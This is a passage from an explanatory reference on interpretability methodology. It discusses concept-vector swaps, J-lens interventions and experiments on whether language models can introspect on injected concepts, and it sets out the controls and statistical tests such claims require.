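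Closer analysis split this apparent representation of an abstract relation into two parts, one for the identity of each word. Copying both words from another sentence pair also copies whether one entails the other, just as copying a and b copies their sum. The perfect score was therefore correct about the effects of the swap but misleading about what the model stored. In the network that compared equalities, by contrast, the part that represented w = x did not split into w and x, because the network had kept whether they were equal and discarded their individual values.

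Researchers can check for this by searching inside the subspace for a smaller part that carries only one of the words. They can also compare two programs, for example one that looks up the number of legs from the animal, whatever the text calls it, and one that looks it up from the English word. The programs' predictions differ only when the source is not an English word, such as the French "araignée" (spider). If every source is in English, both programs get the same interchange accuracy, so even a perfect score can't be used to tell which one better describes the model.

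## Whether a report of an injected concept is more than a push toward a word

Most of the swaps so far changed an answer that followed from the inserted content, such as the number of legs an animal has. In another group of experiments, researchers ask the model what it is thinking about, and the right answer is the name of the inserted content. If a researcher adds a vector for "lightning" and the model writes "lightning", the vector may only have raised the score of that word. This makes it especially hard to establish the first premise, that the effect is not just a push toward the output word.

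*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imagined case. Someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that drive it to say "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the stimulation supplies the last word. Nothing in the model registers a thought about love before it finishes the sentence.

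A model's report of an injected concept could support three different claims. The first is that the injection made the word more likely. The second is that the concept was available for report, meaning that the model could retrieve it when a question called for it and otherwise did not mention it. The third is that the model detected a change in itself. Neither of the last two claims implies the other, because a model might name the concept without detecting a change, or detect a change without being able to identify the concept.

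### Soccer, rugby and lightning

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" at every token position, the model named rugby as the sport it had thought of. They repeated the test across fourteen categories, using replacements from outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the swap reliably moved the replacement toward the top of the model's ranked answers.

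The J-lens vector for "Rugby" tends, by definition, to raise the score of that word, so this result is expected. The experiment therefore supports little more than the claim that the word became more likely. It doesn't show that the model had settled on a sport before it had to answer.

Another experiment in the paper intervenes on the user's message and looks for the effect in the model's reply. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. They started the reply with a claim to have detected a thought, and let the model name the thought. Without an intervention, the most likely word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown at the comma after "If so" in the user's message. When the researchers added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the user's message, the model named lightning instead. Across 100 concepts,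 it named the injected one in most trials.

The injection made the model write "lightning" only where its reply had to name the thought, not earlier. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the vector makes a concept available for report under the right conditions, rather than pushing the model to say the word regardless of context.

The timing counts against a push strong enough to override the rest of the sentence, but a weaker push could produce the same timing, because grammar and context largely determine the other words of the reply, while almost any noun fits where the thought is named. A stricter comparison would add a second open slot unrelated to thoughts, such as the name of an object on a table. If the injection also put "lightning" there, the word would not depend on the question about thoughts.

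Because the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves, the experiment has no bearing on whether the model noticed a change.

### The small part of a concept vector that the model can name

Gurnee and colleagues also asked which part of a concept's representation makes the concept reportable. They built concept vectors without the J-lens, by recording the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part (a combination of up to 16 J-lens vectors) and a remainder. The J-space part typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

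They repeated the "think of a sport" swaps with each part, scaling every change to the same size, and counted how often the replacement reached the model's five likeliest answers:

| What they swapped | Replacement in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

In the "injected thought" experiment, injecting the J-space part produced reports nearly as well as injecting the J-lens vectors. The remainder produced few reports, even when injected at several times the strength.

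The result could mean that a model stores much of what it knows about soccer in a form it can't put into words, and that a small part makes the concept available to whatever process answers the question. But it could also reflect a push toward the word. The J-space consists of directions that raise the scores of tokens, so the part inside it tends to make the model say words and the part outside it doesn't. We would therefore expect the part inside to make the model say "Rugby" and the part outside not to.

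The definition alone did not guarantee this result. J-lens vectors are averages over other texts, so the remainder could have had its own route to the answer in this prompt. To test this, the researchers swapped or injected the remainder again while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, at every layer and position. The remainder's small effect fell to zero for the swaps and nearly to zero for the injections. The researchers conclude that this effect had passed through the J-space.

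If this control also held the coordinates for "Soccer" and "Rugby" fixed at the last layer, it would have blocked almost any route to the word "Rugby", whether or not that route involved a reportable concept. At the last layer, the Jacobian of the final vector with respect to itself is the identity matrix, so a token's J-lens vector points in the same direction as its row of the unembedding matrix W. Fixing the two coordinates there therefore also fixes the scores of both words, apart from the rescaling step.

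The two-hop experiments help distinguish between the readings because the answer is a different word from the concept. The J-space part succeeded in most of those trials, so it can do more than make the model name the concept. The remainder succeeded in 28 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the naming task, even though the naming task only required the word to reach the top five. The two tests used different prompts and slightly different splits, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the results suggest that the remainder contains usable content about the concept, and that naming tasks are biased toward the part that the J-lens was built to find.

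One of Lindsey's experiments also avoids asking for the concept's name. Lindsey showed a Claude model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey injected a vector for "bread" into the activations before the forced reply, the model more often said the word was intentional. Injecting a random concept, or injecting "bread" only after the reply, did not have the same effect.

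A push toward "bread" can't directly explain this result, because the changed output is about intention. The model must have used the inserted content, perhaps by comparing it with the word in its reply. But that content could have been a plan to write the string "bread", since the vector was taken when the model was about to talk about bread. The result is good evidence that the model could use earlier internal content in a later report, but weaker evidence that this content was a concept.

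### Asking the model whether anything has changed

Lindsey's main experiment also tests detection. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" and that some trials would contain one, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added a concept vector to the residual stream from just before the question to the end of the reply. The vectors represented 50 randomly chosen words and came from the same kind of "Tell me about" prompt that Gurnee and colleagues later used.

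A reply counted as a success only if it claimed to detect an injected concept before naming the right one. Otherwise the push could make the model write the word, and the claim of detection could then be based on that odd word in the reply. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. The released Claude models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials without an injection.

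In one hand-picked example, the vector was the difference between the model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and on a control prompt. The model's output said that it noticed an injected thought and related the thought to loudness or shouting. This is some evidence that the model could report content that did not come from a single word. But capital letters and shouting often occur together in text, so the vector may only have made words for both more likely.

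Lindsey also considered that the vector might push the model to mention the concept, and that claiming to have detected a thought might be the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that told the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the word either way. The model still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials. But Lindsey accepts that a push toward the word could explain the model's successes on simpler questions such as "What are you thinking about?"

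Random vectors rarely led the model to claim detection. They had to be as large as a concept vector at strength 8, compared with strength 2 in the main experiment, and even then the model claimed detection in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it then named followed no clear pattern, so a model can detect an injection without identifying a concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses critics who go further and argue that models detect an anomaly but cannot identify the concept. Lindsey's correct identifications are evidence that this isn't true of every trial, but a claim of detection alone doesn't show that the concept was available to the model.

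### A general shift toward "yes"

An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking the model unrelated questions that it normally answered with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Counting answers can miss such a shift, though. Let d be the score of "yes" minus the score of "no", and suppose an injection adds 5 to d on every question:

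| Question | d before | Probability of "yes" | d after | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −6 | 0.2% | −1 | 27% |
| An easy factual question | −12 | under 0.01% | −7 | 0.1% |

The first question would give almost no false positives and a detection rate like Lindsey's, while the second would show almost no change. The injection would have had the same effect on both, but an experimenter would find this only by comparing the scores themselves.

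Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, made this kind of comparison and concluded that a shift toward answering yes entirely explained the apparent success on yes-or-no questions. *Introspection or entropy?* applied a similar test to open models and concluded that the models fail its criteria for introspection. But Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that no single linear confound of this sort could explain detection, which occurred across varied prompts with no false positives. They traced the ability largely to post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. The disagreement may partly reflect differences between models, so yes-or-no results need to be checked by comparing scores within the same model.

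Hahami and colleagues themselves found tasks that a shift toward "yes" can't explain. When they injected a vector into one of ten sentences, models identified the sentence with up to 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Models also identified the stronger of two injections with up to 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Odd prompts and odd activations

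A model that detects something may not have detected a change to its activations. In Lindsey's design, an injection always makes the model's state unusual, so "something is unusual here" and "someone altered my activations" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two with what they call a gaslight condition, in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

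When asked to choose only between an injected thought and no injection, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B gave few false positives on ordinary prompts and detected a fair share of injections, much as Claude had. But they also classified many of the gaslight prompts as injections. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that the text had been manipulated. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and failed with three.

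The test with two options is slightly unfair, because a model that detects the odd prompt has no accurate option to choose. The test with three options provides one. So in these open models, the reports support at most a claim that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which are not available outside Anthropic.

They also argue that even perfect performance would not establish introspection in a strong sense, which requires the model to represent something about its own representations. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length passed some threshold. It would detect many interventions without representing anything about its own state.

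### Naming a position instead of a word

Raising the score of an injected concept's name does not help a model answer correctly when the correct answer is a position. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used such a task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. Each prompt listed ten labelled words or word fragments. The researchers added a concept vector at one of them, or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own earlier words as evidence.

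They then ran lexical replacement controls, which put an actual word in the text in place of the injection. If the vector for "lightning" acted just as the word "lightning" would at position 6, writing "lightning" there should also make the model answer "6". They tried this for 100 concepts at all ten positions, and repeated it with random words from the vocabulary. In another control, they injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. With the digits 0 to 9 in order as labels, the models named the right position in these percentages of trials:

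| Model | Concept vector | Random vector | Concept word in text | Random word in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Across all six sets of labels, accuracy with replaced words stayed between 0.87 and 11.13 per cent, and the concept's own word had no consistent advantage over a random one. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the injection works like an edit to the prompt and the model picks the word that looks out of place. It also shows that inserting a concept vector and inserting the word can have very different effects.

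The control leaves other explanations open. The instructions asked for an externally added vector, so "none" was the correct answer when a word had been replaced. Low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the models failed to notice the replacement. The researchers also chose the ten candidates so that the model had no strong preference among them, not because they shared a topic, so a new word may not have looked odd in the list. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well the models detect odd words when asked to. The injections were also three to six times as long as the original activations, so they differed from an ordinary word in strength as well as in content.

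The random vectors control for the difference in strength, and the models' failure to locate them is also evidence against a detector that responds only to length, like the one Singh and colleagues imagine. But the comparison is uneven because Zou and colleagues selected the concept vectors by performance and didn't do the same for the random ones. They searched each model's English vocabulary, kept the 300 concepts whose positions the model identified best, and tested 100 of them. The results show that some concept vectors are much easier to locate than typical random ones, but not how easy a typical concept vector is to locate.

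Detection was also unreliable for some labels. With the digits in shuffled order, Llama reported a change instead of answering "none" on 87 per cent of prompts without an injection.

Experiments by Zou and colleagues suggest that a report takes at least two steps. They found a group of attention heads, which they call gate heads, that influence whether the model names any position, and one or two router heads in a later layer that help select which. They recorded the gate heads' outputs while injecting a vector at one position, and the router heads' outputs while injecting at a different one. They then patched both sets of outputs into a run with no injection. The models named the position from the router recording in 38 to 40 per cent of trials, and the position from the gate recording in only 3 to 5 per cent. When the gate heads were reset to their no-injection values, the models tended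 to answer "none" even if the router heads still carried the position.

The vector therefore does not translate directly into a label. Zou and colleagues see this as indirect evidence that the model processes information about its own state before reporting it. By Singh and colleagues' standard, this could still be ordinary processing of an unusual activation. Either way, the task does not require the model to identify the concept. A model could locate every injection of "lightning" without using any information about lightning, so success supports the third claim but not the second.

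### Replications across many models

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviewed a year of this research. Shiller repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results various hypotheses could explain without introspection. Shiller concluded that the results are "fairly messy" and that other factors can account for much of what looks like a model's access to its own states.

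The review also examines how a model's correct answers relate to its denials of having mental states, which stem from its identity as an AI. These denials make success rates harder to interpret, because a model trained to deny having thoughts would make few false claims of detection even if it could not introspect, and it might also deny a thought it had detected. This may be why some of Lindsey's "helpful-only" models, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, made many false claims, while others detected more injections than their rate of false claims could explain.

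Shiller considers the question open because outsiders can't directly test the models most likely to have the ability. But if simpler factors explain similar results in open models, researchers with access to the leading models have to show that those factors don't explain their own results. For Claude, they could start by adding the option of a manipulated prompt and by asking questions about the injected concept that the model can answer correctly without naming it.

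## The controls that a claim about concepts needs

The tests so far come from different experiments on different models. A claim that a swap replaced a concept needs all of them to succeed on the same swap. The swap of "spider" for "ant" is a good example, since the prompt names neither animal and the answer still changes from "8" to "6". There are four rival hypotheses about what the swap does:

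- **Push toward a word:** it raises the score of "ant", now or later in the text, and does nothing else that matters.
- **Smuggled answer:** the vector for "ant" overlaps with the vector for "6", so the swap changes the number directly.
- **Bundle of associations:** the vector raises "ant", "insect", "colony" and "6" together, and the question determines which one comes out on top.
- **Replaced concept:** later layers work out the answer from whichever animal the activation represents.

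A push toward "ant" can't explain the answer "6", but the other three hypotheses all predict it. The experiment therefore needs prompts for which those three predict different answers.

### Six tests of one swap

1. New question: "In this game, a spider scores 40 points and an ant scores 70. The animal that spins webs scores". Only the prompt connects ants with 70, so a vector averaged over unrelated texts is unlikely to contain that number.
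2. Question in French: the same game with "araignée" and "fourmi" in the rules, but still with the vectors for the English words.
3. Multi-token replacement: the original question about legs, with a vector for "hermit crab" in place of the one for "ant". Hermit crabs have ten legs.
4. Homograph: "A search engine finds new pages by sending out a spider, which is a kind of". This spider is a program.
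5. Unrelated attribute: "Eight children watched the animal that spins webs. The number of children was".
6. Direct swap of the answer: "8" for "6" in the original question, starting at different depths, compared with the swap of the animals.

The table of predictions below is this reference's own construction, not a published result.

| Test | Push toward a word | Smuggled answer | Bundle of associations | Replaced concept |
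|---|---|---|---|---|
| New question | 40 | 40, but "6" gains | 40, but "6" and "insect" gain | 70 |
| Question in French | 40 | 40, but "6" gains | 40, but "6" and perhaps "insecte" gain | 70 |
| Multi-token replacement | 8, but "hermit" gains | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Homograph | "program", but "ant" gains | "program" | "insect" gains | "program" |
| Unrelated attribute | eight | "six" gains | "six" gains | eight |
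| Direct swap of the answer | only the answer swap gives 6 | both swaps start to work at the same depth | both start at about the same depth | the animal swap starts to work earlier |

In the game, the experimenter must apply the swap only from "The animal that spins webs" onward. The swap exchanges two coordinates, so applying it at every position would also exchange the ant and the spider in the rules. The animal in the last sentence would then be an ant, but ants would score 40, so the answer would still be 40 and a perfect swap would seem to have failed.

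A model could also pass the English version by matching the string "ant" in the rules. The French version makes this harder, and rules that describe the animals without naming them would make it even harder.

The multi-token test alone can't distinguish between the last three hypotheses, but it rules out a vector that works only through a word's first token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a prompt that identified Tchaikovsky only by his ballets and asked for his nationality, which the model gave as "Russian". The researchers had built a vector for each composer's full name by averaging the activations just before the name in passages that lead up to it. Swapping Tchaikovsky's vector for Beethoven's changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors of the first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", did not. A full-name vector built this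 way could still contain the composer's nationality, so the experimenter should also use "hermit crab" in the game.

For the homograph, the experimenter should report the activation's coordinate along the "spider" vector as well as the answer. If the coordinate is as large for the program as for the animal, the vector represents the word form. If it is close to zero for the program, the swap hardly changes the activation, and the unchanged answer shows that the vector is specific to the animal but does not show what inserting "ant" would do.

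Success rates also need a scale, and *Interchange Interventions & DAS*, a short explainer on learned swaps, recommends measuring them between a floor and a ceiling. In the game, the floor is how often a control vector produces "70", and the ceiling is how often the model answers "70" when the prompt really describes an ant. If these are 5 and 85 per cent, a swap that succeeds on 61 per cent of prompts has achieved (61 − 5) / (85 − 5), or 70 per cent, of the possible change.

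### What each baseline excludes

**Random directions of equal size.** The experimenter replaces the change that the swap makes with a random vector of the same length. If the answer changes just as often, any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. But this baseline is easy to beat, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost every direction the model uses. A stricter control uses vectors from the model's own activations on unrelated text, as Gurnee and colleagues did in some of their ablations. If the experimenter trained the direction, the control should be a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

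**Directions for unrelated words.** Vectors for "table" and "chair" are as word-like as those for "spider" and "ant", so if swapping them also produces "6", the effect doesn't depend on the animal. Words from the same category give a harder test. In the spider test, swapping in the vector for "crab" should produce "10". Gurnee and colleagues ran a same-category control with countries. Removing the vector for "France" made the model worse at avoiding that answer, and suppressing another country's vector by the same amount had a significantly smaller effect.

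Another control is to intervene along the same word's row of the unembedding matrix W. This direction raises the word's score at the last layer, so adding it does little more than make the model more likely to output the word. On two-hop prompts, removing J-lens vectors changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing these row directions, and swaps along J-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often. This is evidence that J-lens vectors do more than raise a word's probability, although the rows might have weaker effects simply because earlier layers use different directions.

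In the **removal without insertion** control, the experimenter removes the "spider" component and adds nothing. "6" may be the model's next most likely answer after "8". If so, removal alone will produce "6", and the vector for "ant" contributed nothing.

Removal can also miss content that is carried by a second component as well, but insertion can reveal it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, but setting A to 1 does when the input is 0. If A carried the concept of a spider and B the English word, an experimenter who only removed content could conclude that neither mattered.

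**Holding other coordinates fixed.** To test whether swapping the animals also inserts the answer directly, the experimenter keeps the coordinates for "6" and "8" at their original values during the swap. The experimenter must stop holding them fixed before the layers where the model normally produces the number, or the control would also block an answer that the model worked out from the new animal. When Gurnee and colleagues held the intermediate's J-space coordinates fixed on two-hop prompts, the success rate of swaps outside the J-space fell from 28 to 6 per cent. This method can rule out only the routes that the experimenter thinks to block.

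The experimenter should choose the layers and strength using one set of animals and questions, and report the result on a held-out set. Trying 25 layers at five strengths means testing 125 settings. If each had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, and the settings were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95¹²⁵, or 99.8 per cent. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real figure is lower, but the best setting will still look better than it is.

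### Long answers

All six tests measure the next token, but many experiments let the model write a long response after the intervention. This makes the cause of a change much harder to identify, because suppressing a word also changes the text from which the model predicts later tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness and removed the ten strongest J-lens components at each position over a range of layers. The narration became detached and mechanical, while other changes of the same size had little effect. Without the intervention, "thinking" was among the lens's top ten tokens at 58 per cent of the layers and positions they examined, and "feeling" at 17 per cent. The intervention may therefore have removed content that the model uses to describe experience. It may also have made words like "thinking" and "feeling" slightly less likely, so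 that one mechanical sentence led to the next.

A small calculation shows how much the second process could add. Suppose that a sentence about experience follows another one with probability 0.98, and follows a mechanical sentence with probability 0.20. In the long run, the share of sentences about experience is

0.20 / (1 − 0.98 + 0.20) = 91%

If the intervention lowers both probabilities by 0.10, the share becomes

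0.10 / (1 − 0.88 + 0.10) = 45%

The direct effect on each sentence is 10 percentage points, but the response as a whole changes by 46.

Random vectors of the same size don't test for this, because they don't favour one style over another. Gurnee and colleagues did not intervene on the vectors for tokens already among the ten most likely to come next, which reduces the immediate effect on the next token. But a J-lens vector also affects words later in the text. A better control would lower the scores of the same words at the output and leave the activations alone. If the narration became just as mechanical, the missing words would be enough to explain it. The experimenter could also give the model the same fixed text with and without the intervention and compare the scores at one position.

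Long answers can also hide an effect. The same kind of ablation harmed Claude's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps replaced what the model would otherwise have had to hold internally. In the spider test, a model that first wrote "Spiders have eight legs" could recover the original animal from its own text.

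### Explanations of untrained networks

Neuroscientists once scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations, and the standard analyses of the time found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same flaw, because many of its methods also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

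*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* examined sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can try to interpret. In many settings, features from random networks received interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained networks.

Méloux and colleagues propose to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against an explicit alternative. An experimenter applies the same method to B control versions of the network and computes

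p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 controls, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small number of controls can give a significant result.

They tried this on BERT, an early language model, with probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from its activations. At every layer, the probes did far better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the tokens, and it survives a pass through random layers. Similarly, a probe might identify the spider from the token "webs" in a network that has learned nothing.

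A network with random weights is a less useful control for the swap itself. It can't answer questions about legs or games, so it would almost never produce "70", and a trained model would do better whatever the vector represented. This control is more useful when an experimenter trains the direction on the desired answers, as in the searches that found variables in untrained networks. Méloux and colleagues list other controls, including shuffled labels, partly trained models and random rotations of the activations, and note that each tests something different. For a J-lens swap, a natural choice is to insert the vectors for 20 other animals and count how many make "70" at least as likely as the vector for "ant" does.

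They also define what it means for an experiment to single out one explanation. Given a set of candidate explanations and a set of questions about the network, the error L of explanation e is

L(e) = average difference between the answers that e predicts and the network's answers

An experiment cannot distinguish between explanations that share the lowest error. On the question about legs, the smuggled answer, the bundle of associations and the replaced concept all predict "6", so all three have zero error when the swap works. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the tied explanations. Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly.

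One objection they consider is that better methods, not statistics, will fix these failures. They reply that many of the proposed fixes, such as random baselines and cross-validation, are themselves statistical. Their framework doesn't stop a researcher from choosing candidates that favour one explanation, but it does require the researcher to report the choice. The four hypotheses about the spider are a short list of candidates. If none of them predicted the results well, the list would be incomplete.

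### Seventy-six successes in 192 trials

The count of 76 successful swaps out of 192, in the test that included France and China, can serve as an example of how to treat such a result. The success rate is 0.396. If the trials were independent, its standard error would be

√(0.396 × 0.604 / 192) = 0.035

and the 95 per cent confidence interval would be 0.396 ± 1.96 × 0.035, or 33 to 47 per cent.

The trials are not independent. They involve only 48 ordered pairs, such as France to China, each tested once on each of four questions. If the vector for "China" is poor, it will probably fail on several of those questions. Each of the 16 items also served as the source in 12 trials, so one weakly active vector could cause many failures.

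If trials that share a pair, or share a source, always had the same outcome, the effective number of observations would be much smaller:

| Independent unit | Number of units | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 192 | 33–47% |
| Ordered pair | 48 | 26–53% |
| Source item | 16 | 16–64% |

These are extreme cases, since trials in a group don't always have the same result. Calculating the real interval requires each trial's result.

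The four categories provide only four data points for predicting success in a new category. The rates were 88 per cent for countries and zero for number words, with months and animals averaging 35 per cent. Even if months and animals had the same rate, which would minimise the spread, a standard interval based on the four rates would run from zero to 97 per cent. The average of 40 per cent therefore gives almost no information about how often the swap would work for a new category such as musical instruments.

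Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how to handle clustered trials. They patched the activation at the line break of a rhyming couplet and counted how often the second line took the rhyme from the source prompt. At the best layer in Gemma-3-27B, this happened in 63 of 100 samples, but the samples came from only five pairs of prompts. They therefore resampled the five pairs with replacement 10,000 times, recomputing the rate each time, and got an interval of 48 to 78 per cent. Treating the samples as independent would have given a narrower interval of 54 to 72 per cent. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent.

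The average also doesn't show which trials succeeded, and that pattern matters most for a claim about concepts. Suppose that an experiment tests 12 pairs with four questions each, and 24 of the 48 trials succeed, a rate of 50 per cent. If six pairs succeed on every question and six on none, the result suggests that the swap replaced something the four questions share, at least for six of the pairs. If every pair succeeds on capitals and languages but fails on continents and currencies, the same rate suggests that the swap changed only some facts about each country.

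Chance would rarely produce the first pattern. If each trial succeeded independently with probability one half, a pair would succeed on all four questions one time in 16, and at least six of 12 pairs would do so about once in 25,000 experiments.

For countries, the intervention failed in six of 48 trials, so it succeeded on all four questions for between six and ten of the 12 pairs. The number is six if each failure was in a different pair, and ten if all the failures were in two pairs. For months and animals, it succeeded in 34 of 96 trials, so the number of pairs with four successes could be anywhere from zero to eight out of 24. Experimenters should report this number alongside the average.

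### How strong a claim to make

The appropriate wording depends on which tests the swap has passed:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe or the lens finds "spider" | "This activation contains information about spiders" |
| The vector raises "ant" more than random vectors and vectors for other words do | "This direction affects this token" |
| The swap changes "8" to "6", but removal alone does not | "This direction affects the answer to this question" |
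| The swap works earlier than a direct swap of the answer, and also gives "70" in the game | "Later layers use this content to work out an answer" |
| The same pair succeeds on all of several held-out questions | "Several computations use this content" |
| The result also holds in French, with descriptions and with multi-token replacements, but not for the program | "This content stays the same across these wordings and languages" |
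| In addition, the model needs the original content on the same input, the swapped activations resemble natural ones, and unrelated answers stay the same | "This concept was replaced" |

Ma and Rui's results show why finding information in an activation supports only the weakest claim. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break, but patching that activation had almost no effect on the second line.

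A swap can pass a later test even if it fails an earlier one. If it works in English and French, but only for the number of legs, it supports the claim that this direction affects the answer to this question in two languages. Even the strongest claim should name the model, the item pairs and the languages tested, because a swap between spiders and ants in one model is little evidence about number words or about another model.
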